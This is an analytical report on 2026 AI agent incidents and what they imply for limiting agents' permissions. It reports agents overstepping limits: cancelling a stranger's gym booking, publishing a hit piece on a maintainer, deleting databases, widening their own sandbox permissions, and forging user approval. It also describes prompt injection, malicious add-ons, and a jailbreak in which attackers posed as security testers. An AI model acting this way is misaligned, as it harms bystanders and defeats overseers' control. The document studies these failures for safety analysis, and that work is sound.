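Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes months earlier than the rules allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent tested the system, found that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird up to third. The agent told him what it had done, but when he asked it to reverse the change, it said it could not put the other person back.

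Press reports appeared in August 2026, though the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page dates the event to 30 April. In Sharma's account, the agent removed a stranger to help its user. The database describes the removal as happening while the agent was testing whether it could cancel reservations, which would make it a careless experiment on a real person's booking. That version fits slightly better with the agent stopping after one removal, which still left two people ahead of Bird.

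Either way, Bird had asked for a better place and the agent chose how to get it. The harm was trivial, and it was easy to do because the gym's software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. But the agent found a security flaw and used it against somebody else, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. ChaosGPT, which had explicit orders to do harm, only posted some tweets.

The other case concerns Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it. The project required human involvement in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. Willison reported at the time that the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, where it accused Shambaugh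 of gatekeeping and said his "prejudice" was hurting matplotlib.

The post ran to about 1,100 words and contained personal research on Shambaugh, some of it wrong. It did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But it did persuade some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Ars Technica then published an article that attributed made-up, AI-generated quotations to him, and withdrew it.

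The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously and said the agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The sandbox protected the owner's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This weakened provider monitoring, one of the remaining restraints.

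Whether the agent acted on its own is less certain than most headlines implied. Shambaugh found that its GitHub activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that it published the attack eight hours in. This suggests automation, but the owner could have sent it instructions at any point. The owner denies having ordered the post or read it beforehand. One line of the denial says "I did tell it what to say", although the surrounding sentences suggest a missing "not". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These estimates seem reasonable, and they leave a 25% chance that the best-known case of an agent attacking a stranger was at least partly a person's doing.

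OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. The version the owner published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole". The owner did not know when some of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have written them. Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training, and he says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse a direct request for such an attack through their websites. A model may be less likely to refuse a harmful step that comes up in the middle of a long job and that nobody explicitly requested.

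The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. The owner, who could have stopped the agent at any time, told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack. The agent went quiet only after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down.

A third incident affected outsiders but looks more like a blunder. The software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Daily Star.

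Backups are little use to the victims in these two cases. Lemkin and Crane could get their data back from a provider, but Shambaugh could not make people forget an accusation, and the person on the waiting list had no control over Bird's agent. Requiring the user's approval before an agent published a post or cancelled a booking could have prevented both acts, if the user had paid attention. Pessimists predict that agents will shift from blunders to competent but unwanted acts. These two small cases, one of them disputed, are only slight evidence of that shift.

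### Did the open scaffolds do worse?

The six main cases divide evenly between open scaffolds and company-run agents.

| Case | Type of agent | Main loss | Recovery | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yue's inbox | Open scaffold | Hundreds of emails trashed or archived | Probably possible, unconfirmed | Yue killed the processes |
| MJ Rathbun | Open scaffold | Damage to Shambaugh's reputation | An apology, but the post stayed online | Apparently the owner, after days |
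| Gym waiting list | Open scaffold | A stranger's place on the list | None | The agent stopped after one removal |
| Replit | Company-run | Records on over 1,200 executives | Replit recovered the data | Nothing, the deletion was complete |
| PocketOS | Company-run | Live database and recent backups | Railway recovered the data after about three days | Nothing, the deletion was complete |
| Claude Code | Company-run | 48,218 live files and their history | None reported | Nothing, the deletion was complete |

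Company-run agents destroyed far more data than open scaffolds did. Both unrequested acts against strangers came from open scaffolds, although the PocketOS deletion also hurt businesses that had never chosen to use an agent. If company-run agents were the more restricted group, this would suggest that restrictions do little to limit the size of an accident but perhaps help limit who gets hurt.

Six cases are too few to support that conclusion, and the agents were doing different work. Programmers used the company-run agents on databases and large collections of files, while OpenClaw's users mostly wanted help with errands and correspondence. The agents in the gym and PocketOS cases ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and each used an interface that allowed more than its users expected. The gym agent made a stranger lose a place in a queue, while the PocketOS agent disrupted a company's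 customers for days. The harm differed mainly because of what each agent had access to, since the gym agent had no production database to delete.

The restrictions on the two groups also differed less than you would expect from the labels. Replit's freeze and the rules at PocketOS were written instructions to the model, much like Yue's request to wait for approval. MJ Rathbun, running on an open scaffold, had a sandbox and separate accounts, while the PocketOS agent could read a file containing a powerful token. Publicity distorts the sample further. Yue's story spread because her job is to make AI behave as intended, and Lemkin already had an audience of software entrepreneurs. An unknown person who lost the same emails might never have made the news. Six selected stories also cannot give accident rates without a rough estimate of how many people use each kind of agent and for how long.

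Some of the cases contain better comparisons. Before the PocketOS accident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. If the delay had been there at the time, Crane could have reversed the agent's deletion as soon as he noticed it.

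Yue's instruction to ask for approval, by contrast, worked for weeks on a small inbox and failed on a large one. Such an instruction works only if the scaffold keeps it in the model's context and the model follows it, and both get harder as a job gets longer. Railway's delay doesn't depend on either, and nor does a check on who may cancel a gym booking. That check would have protected the person on the waiting list whichever scaffold Bird had used.

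## What damage came through attackers and insecure set-ups?

Those accidents involved no attackers, but a thief who takes over an agent can at once get all the email, files and passwords it has access to. In early 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons and tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach over the internet, but much less evidence of what thieves had taken. The best documented damage came from spies and criminals who used agents as their own tools.

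### OpenClaw's first months

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project, then called Clawdbot. It ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out by running commands and handling files, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. By then it could use models from several companies and had a marketplace for add-ons, ClawHub.

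OpenClaw gained about 60,000 GitHub stars in the four days after its last renaming. On 3 March it overtook React, a popular tool for building web pages, as GitHub's most-starred software project. By late April it had over 360,000 stars, more than twice as many as Auto-GPT had after a year. A craze in China drove part of the growth. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project began moving to a foundation.

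OpenClaw spread faster than earlier open scaffolds probably because people could use it without programming, by messaging it as they would a friend. It can use the files, command line and web browser of the computer it runs on, and it remembers things between sessions. Owners can also connect it to Gmail, Slack, GitHub, social media and their house lights. Steinberger himself warned that "most non-techies should not install this" (quoted in Cruz, *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*), and the installer also displayed warnings.

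The project's security work lagged behind its popularity. In its first weeks as OpenClaw, it had no security team, and nobody had to review an add-on before it was listed in ClawHub. Li and colleagues found more than 100 security advisories in public trackers by April, including nine added over four days in March.

### Installations open to the internet

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many owners wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and put the control panel directly on the internet. Online influencers recommended this, according to Cruz, who studied the spread of OpenClaw for the security company Bitsight. An intruder who gets into the panel can do whatever the agent can do, such as reading the owner's mail, writing to colleagues in the owner's name or copying an employer's private code. Versions from before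 the last renaming could run with no password. Later ones required a password or an access token, but accepted one that was only a single letter.

Published counts of open installations range from about 1,800 to half a million. The lowest is in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The highest comes from a search that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran during a conference interview in March, according to the website Claw Times. Most of the others come from companies that scan the internet for particular programs. Two of these counts are in Cruz's article and Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. A third company, SecurityScorecard, kept a running total, which is why Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw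 instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* give different figures. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a new count from the end of March, based on Censys data.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,800 | Early in the year | OECD | Open installations that had reportedly leaked keys and other data |
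| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Control panels visible on the internet, most of which still asked for a token |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Every different installation seen in 13 days of scans |
| 40,214 | February | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard's running total, early on |
| Over 135,000 | February | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | SecurityScorecard's running total, later |
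| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts | Installations that answered on four network ports that day |
| Almost 500,000 | March | Claw Times | Results of Maor's live search |

Much of the disagreement comes from dates and definitions. Cruz's total includes machines that were online on only one of the 13 days. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses instead would have given a total nearly 30% lower.

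Maor's figure is the hardest to accept. He said the number had roughly doubled in a week, from 230,000, yet CyberDesserts found 63,070 installations with the same search engine at the end of the month. CyberDesserts searched only four ports, which would miss some machines, but probably not seven out of eight. Maor's search may have matched pages that only mentioned OpenClaw, or counted some machines several times. CyberDesserts published its query, so 63,070 is the better estimate for a single day in March.

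CyberDesserts takes the fall from 135,000 as a sign that owners responded to warnings. This is plausible, though the two figures come from different companies. Taking an agent's control panel off the internet does not change the agent's permissions.

Some thefts very likely happened, but these counts of open installations don't show how many. SecurityScorecard linked 549 open installations to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't mean that anybody got in through OpenClaw. Attackers were certainly looking for open installations. One group of researchers quoted by Cruz set up a decoy and recorded the first probes within minutes. On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 internet addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, although other programs use that port too. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*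 refers to confirmed break-ins in several countries, but it is another AI-generated summary and gives no victims' names or amounts.

### Malicious add-ons

An OpenClaw add-on, or skill, is a set of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with programs for it to run. Anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish one on the ClawHub marketplace, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The company Koi Security began auditing the marketplace in late January and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. By 5 February, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data, and the keys that give access to servers and paid AI models.

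*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) puts Koi's later total at 824. Other researchers found far fewer. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub in which the team confirmed 76 highly malicious skills by hand, but did not have time to check everything its software had flagged. The largest survey, summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026), covered 98,380 skills from public registries and found 157 whose behaviour was demonstrably malicious. That is about one in 600, compared with one in eight in Koi's first audit. The surveys used different standards of proof and covered different collections, and attackers had flooded ClawHub with near-identical skills just when Koi was looking.

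These figures count packages, so they don't measure how many people installed one. ClawHub's download numbers are not a reliable measure of that either, because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them used the same deception, a harmless-looking task that supposedly required installing other software first. Criminals have long hidden harmful code in packages that programmers download, and the study concludes that most of these skills used the same method in a new marketplace. But at least two of the skills rewrote the agent's description of its identity and purpose. This could be harder to fix than a stolen password, which the victim can change, because the agent might keep working for the attacker until its owner noticed.

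### Hostile text

A model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of an email or web page as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in something the agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden text telling the agent to reveal private information. OpenClaw's long-term memory adds to the danger, because the agent may store a planted rule and follow it in later jobs.

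Li and colleagues say an agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads outside content, and can send information out. WebGPT read outside content but had no access to private data. A personal assistant that answers email needs all three, so its owner can't remove one without making it less useful.

The clearest reported losses from hostile prompts involve other agents. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a disguised prompt that made a trading bot linked to Grok, X's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists this case and another from the same month, in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled attackers to take over well-known people's Instagram accounts. Those account holders had not chosen to use an agent.

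Company-run agents are not clearly better protected. In 2025, a team at IBM Research tested two commercial agent products by attacking them, using access that the developers had provided. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team gained control of the environments where both agents ran, and that the weaknesses resembled those already known from open-source agents. The developers of one product had relied on the user's approval as a safeguard, but the testers could hide instructions from the user that the agent would still read, so the approval gave very little protection. Two tests can't establish how common such faults are, but these products had gone through the stricter reviews that companies are supposed to have.

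### What users and developers reported

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, published in October, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Toronto tried to find out what went wrong in ordinary use of OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 posts about it, written between January and July, from 13 Reddit forums. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and the researchers read these and kept 162. They had told the models to include anything doubtful, and when they checked 200 posts that both models had rejected, they found none that belonged in the study. They also examined 358 security-labelled issues on the project's GitHub page, where users and developers report faults, and kept 180.

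They then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The 342 reports yielded 521 matches across 59 types of weakness. Just over a third of the matches concerned access, such as open control panels or agents with more permissions than their work required. The next largest groups were leaks of private data (18%) and failures to separate outside content from instructions (17%). One user complained that the agent had begun sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another slept while an agent repeated a failing step for six hours and used about 2 million tokens, a problem similar to the complaints about Auto-GPT.

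Akhond and colleagues stress that a match means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness. They did not confirm that an attacker could exploit it, or that one had. Some of the posts they quote do not describe an incident. One is a general warning about what a malicious email could do, and another repeats the news that over 900 installations were open. A single post could also produce several matches. The study is therefore a good guide to which faults users and developers noticed, but it is not a record of 521 breaches.

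The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 suggested remedies. Of these, 27% were limits on what the agent may access, 17% were isolation from the rest of the computer, and 10% were network restrictions, so more than half were some form of partial boxing. One commenter recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes to code. The other remedies were monitoring, careful handling of passwords, human approval and distrust of add-ons. Most of these commenters presumably wanted to keep using OpenClaw, and suggested boxing because they were concerned about passwords and bills rather than because of any theory about superintelligence.

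### Spies and criminals with agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation carried out largely with its own product, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group backed by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

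The human operators chose the targets and decided what to take, but Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The agent mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to the spies. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

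The agent often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers these errors a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. Monitoring worked better than the refusals. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it was so persistent, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and warned the victims. By then, the operators had already stolen data from some of them. Anthropic puts no monetary value on the losses, and outsiders can't easily check its 80 to 90% estimate, which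 rests on the company's own records.

The second case concerns ransomware, the crime of scrambling a victim's data and demanding money for the key. On 1 July 2026, Clark (2026) described in *JADEPUFFER* what his team at the security company Sysdig considered the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for whoever was behind it. The agent entered through an unpatched server that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved to a separate production database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. When a login failed, the agent found and corrected the fault within 31 seconds, too fast for a person to have written the fix.

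The extortion was badly botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from programming documentation. It is also a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether it belonged to the attacker or a stranger. The agent claimed in its notes that it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of this.

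Other specialists disputed that the AI had acted on its own. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who argued that a human, apparently an unskilled one, had directed the agent. Clark's account is consistent with this, since he doesn't know where the agent got the password to the database server. By late August, the notes to Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an interview with Clark and a colleague, called the attack "one of the first" of its kind and mentioned that a human had directed it.

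Later in July the same operator returned to the same Langflow server with better tools. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a purpose-built program that encrypts about 180 kinds of file, including trained AI models, and this time the attackers could keep a usable key. Clark estimates that replacing one such model could cost a company $75,000 to $500,000, but he reports no actual loss of that size. The second attack may have hurt nobody, because the Langflow server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions text "planted" for the agent to read, and the server was still open to the same attack after his first report. The databases deleted in the first attack were on a different machine, and Clark knows about them from commands that Sysdig captured.

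The $200,000 in tokens is the largest theft with a stated value in any of these cases. Atherton's list also includes $75 million in reported proceeds of scam networks that used an AI-powered platform, but the entry does not attribute that money to an agent's actions.

### Do the breaches support boxing?

The hijacked agents could do harm without bad aims of their own, by obeying the wrong person or running the wrong program. The attacker's gain depended on what the owner had connected to the agent. An attacker could do much more with a company's code and passwords than with an empty mailbox. So there is a good case for limiting an agent's permissions even if AI never pursues goals of its own.

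An owner might reply that the assistant needs this access to be useful, and that most open installations led to no known loss. This is a fair argument if the owner risks only their own data. It is weaker if the agent can read other people's letters or an employer's files, because others then share a risk they had no say in.

The ordinary security case does not support every feature of the old box, however. A strong password and careful vetting of add-ons keep outsiders away from an agent but don't restrict the agent itself. Narrow permissions and a restricted network connection do both, but even these are usually designed on the assumption that the agent isn't trying to escape. In the IBM tests, testers got through some companies' barriers by controlling what the agents read, which suggests that an AI with similar skill and its own reasons to escape could have used the same gaps. The tests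 are useful evidence about how strong real boxes are, but not about whether an AI would try to leave one.

In both the espionage and the ransomware, people supplied the malicious purpose, as ChaosGPT's owner had done. Two and a half years after ChaosGPT's tweets, an agent helped break into several important organisations. Some of the difference between the tweets and the break-ins is due to the operators, since professional spies prepare more carefully than somebody making a video. But much of it must come from better models, which gives the pessimists some support. The espionage and ransomware are still evidence of what agents can do for people who want to cause harm. The cancelled gym booking and the attack on Shambaugh are more relevant as evidence of agents harming people without being told to, even though they did much less damage.

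## How often do such incidents happen, and how severe are they?

News reports of accidents and break-ins cannot show how often they happen. The largest attempt at a proper count is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. It searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems working against their users and found 698 separate incidents in five months, none of them catastrophic. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over that time.

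### How the study counted

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which can involve only disobedience or only concealment. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails is included, although the agent hid nothing. The total also includes some cases involving ordinary chatbots rather than agents. For example, X's chatbot Grok told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Many of the incidents did no damage.

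Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the team collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI along with a word suggesting scheming or alarm. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the team wanted transcripts of what the system wrote as well as the user's opinion of it. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts and kept doubtful ones, leaving 183,420 candidates.

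A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the candidates and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. The team instructed it to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. Several of these described the same events, so the team's software merged posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. The team also checked 14 viral cases individually and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

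To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' joint ratings was 0.77, higher than that of the eight other models the team tried.

That is a good result, but the team had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. Among the real candidates, only about one in 200 scored 5 or more, so even a tiny error rate matters. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 500, it would produce about 365 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule that out.

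### Strong evidence and serious damage

| Score | Incidents | What the score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 516 | Clear evidence, but partial, slightly doubtful or about something minor |
| 6 | 152 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | 29 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert |
| 8 | 1 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both disobedient and covert |
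| 9 | 0 | The top of the scale |

These scores rate the evidence that a system schemed, and partly how deliberate its behaviour looked. The model scored the size of the damage separately. The only 8 went to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh on its blog. Another incident scored 7 at most, though Claude Code deleted two and a half years of students' submitted work by running `terraform destroy`, a command that dismantles a project's servers and databases.

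Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counted. A minimum score of 6 would have reduced the total from 698 incidents to 182. The total is therefore sensitive to one-point differences in judgement, which are plausible because the two experts did not always agree.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to reverse, because the agents mainly worked with code and data that had backups. In one exception, Google's programming agent, Antigravity, wiped an entire drive that held years of photographs and client work after a user asked it to clear a cache. In another, an agent at Amazon's cloud business reportedly caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding an environment, though the details are not public.

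The largest loss with a stated value came from an agent that managed a cryptocurrency token. A stranger asked it for a small sum, and it sent him 5.2% of the token's supply, worth about $270,000. The price then fell by 60%. The whole supply had been worth about $5.2 million, so holders lost roughly $3 million on paper. That loss is serious for them, but it is about 0.3% of $1 billion.

The most serious allegation comes from a lawsuit that links an OpenAI chatbot, not an agent, to a murder-suicide. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot had confirmed a vulnerable man's paranoid beliefs.

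According to the study, misunderstood instructions could explain the worst data losses at least as well as scheming could. So in this dataset, the clearest signs of scheming and the greatest damage mostly appear in different incidents. If pessimists are right, the two should coincide more often as models improve.

Some of the less damaging incidents are more directly relevant to boxing because the agents got past restrictions. After an owner revoked its access to the chat service Discord, one agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. OpenAI's Codex, running in a sandbox where it could only read files, noted the restriction in its reasoning, then widened its own permissions and wrote a file. Google's Gemini, in a mode that allowed only planning, reportedly started a second agent that could edit code and had it make changes.

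Each of these accounts depends on a user's post, and the agents seem to have been trying to finish a job rather than escape. Still, their actions look a lot like the clumsy early escape attempts that one defender of imperfect boxes had hoped people would notice. People did notice these incidents, at least when the user was watching and chose to report what happened.

### Did July 2026 set a record?

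The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, candidate posts rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints about AI cannot explain most of the growth. Statistical tests also make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the tests cannot separate worse behaviour from wider use of agents or a growing habit of posting good screenshots, and the study leaves all three possibilities open.

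The centre now keeps a running count, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) called this a "record pace". The earlier study had already counted 319 incidents in a month, which seems to conflict with that description.

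Most of the puzzle disappears once the counts are converted to daily rates.

| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

Incidents reached their record rate in the 30 days that ended on 7 August. Sina gives the previous peak as 10.5 incidents a day, in March, so the new one was only about 7% higher. The figure for calendar July was slightly below that for the last month of the study. Most of the near-doubling since June reversed a fall in the spring.

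The different time windows are enough to explain both claims without a change in method. Neither Sina nor Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) mentions such a change, and the observatory's March peak is close to the study's figure for February and March, which suggests that the two series are comparable up to then. The method could still have changed later, for example if a newer model did the scoring.

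The observatory's reported total of 1,664 incidents by 9 August is most likely a running total since monitoring began and includes some incidents from 2025. Sina's headline and Eastern Eye both assign the whole total to 2026, but Eastern Eye also says that monitoring began in November, and the study's data start in October. If the total includes the study's first month, at least 65 of the incidents happened in 2025, which leaves no more than 1,599 for 2026.

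If so, subtracting the study's 698 incidents leaves 966 for the 150 days after the study ended, or 6.4 a day. Even if the total covers only 2026, it includes the 319 incidents of February and March, which leaves at most 1,345, or nine a day. Either way, the average rate after the study was lower than in its last month, so the fivefold rise over the winter did not continue at that speed.

Eastern Eye reports that most of the observatory's incidents did no significant harm, but that a growing share count as higher severity. Severity here refers to how deceptive or disobedient the system was, so the trend does not mean that losses are growing.

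In several of the newer examples, agents forged consent. According to Sina, agents inserted fake user messages into conversations to make it look as if the user had agreed. One agent imitated its user's writing style to forge an order to delete a directory of source code. Another was required by a rule to get human approval for a task, but it invented the approval and went ahead.

If these reports are accurate, approval rules that exist only as text in the conversation have a weakness, because an agent that can write text resembling the user's can give itself permission. Approval through a confirmation button that the agent cannot press would be much harder to fake.

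### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled largely from news reports, lists far fewer incidents than the observatory. Its editors added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and Atherton placed only 11 of them in the group for agents, cybersecurity and misuse. The observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

Some of the 11 are not cases of agents doing harm. One concerns criminals who allegedly used Gemini to make phishing sites, and another concerns a hidden prompt in a Brazilian court petition. In a third, an AI-assisted report by Koi Security, the company that audited OpenClaw's add-ons, allegedly led to the blocking of another company's web addresses.

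Atherton warns against using the size of a group to measure how often something happens. Editors add entries when they get round to researching them, which may be long after the event. The May to July batch includes Yue's loss of emails in February but not several agent cases from late July, which came too late for it. The AI Incident Database's entry numbers rose from 1618 at the end of that batch to 1697 by 21 September.

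The editors' choices can strongly affect the numbers, as the entries on Kosovo show. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, and worked backwards through the local press to find earlier ones. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, more than there are in the group on agents. These counts are not evidence that Kosovo, a country of under two million people, has a larger problem with AI than the world has with agents.

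The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses yet another unit. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) files all of the study's nearly 700 cases as one incident, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* files the 300 or so from July as another.

A third approach is to grade individual events. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, assigned three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models to Level 2 of its own scale for loss of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says the models went beyond their limits and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. In one incident, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during cybersecurity testing that the AI Security Institute had permitted. These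 events may be more worrying than a deleted folder, but a test of an agent's hacking skills is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter such behaviour.

### The missing denominator

None of these sources counts how often people use agents without incident. This makes it impossible to work out whether agents are becoming better or worse behaved. The number of incidents in a count is the product of three things:

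incidents counted = tasks given to AI systems × incidents per task × share of incidents that reach the count

Suppose people gave agents one million tasks in October and there were 65 recorded incidents, or 65 per million tasks. By March, use has risen tenfold, to ten million tasks, and recorded incidents have risen fivefold, to 325. The rate is now 32.5 per million, so each task is half as likely to lead to a recorded incident, even though news reports of a fivefold rise in incidents are correct.

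Other assumptions give very different answers for the same fivefold rise.

| Growth in use | Growth in the share of incidents counted | Change in incidents per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold | None | Halved |
| Fivefold | None | Unchanged |
| Twofold | None | 2.5 times as many |
| Twofold | Twofold | 1.25 times as many |

Use certainly grew during the study. OpenClaw appeared a month after the data begin, and several companies released models better suited to working as agents. But we can't tell from product launches how many tasks people ran. Even a count of tasks would be an imperfect measure, since an agent that works for six hours has many more chances to go wrong than one that answers an email.

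The third factor may explain why incidents fell in the spring, from 10.0 a day in the study's last month to 5.3 in June. The first excitement over OpenClaw may have made people unusually keen to post about their agents, and then worn off. People are unlikely to have halved their use of agents so quickly, and this explanation is simpler than the agents improving and then getting worse again in July. If changes in attention can halve the count in three months, they could also account for a good part of the earlier rise.

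A person deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the risk per task, but people who receive an agent's unwanted messages or lose their place in a queue are affected by the total number of incidents. That total can rise even as agents become safer. If use grows tenfold and the risk per task halves, there will be five times as many incidents. Optimists expect the total to rise as use spreads, so a rising total alone is not evidence against their view.

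### Errors in both directions

The number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number found on X. Companies rarely let programmers publish transcripts of confidential work, and many other users would not recognise the behaviour or bother to report it. Eastern Eye notes that software developers posted most of this year's cases. A hospital or a government office could have had many incidents without any being counted. According to the study, the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents the study found.

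The data also omit successful deceptions, because an agent's lie to its user is recorded only if the user discovers it. If models get better at deceiving people, the number of recorded deceptions could fall even as the problem grows.

Plain blunders are also underrepresented, because the count was designed to detect scheming and the scoring model was instructed to mark ordinary errors down. The deletion of more than 48,000 files through misread Windows junctions would probably have scored below 5. Yet blunders like that have caused some of the largest losses of data, so the count must miss much of the damage.

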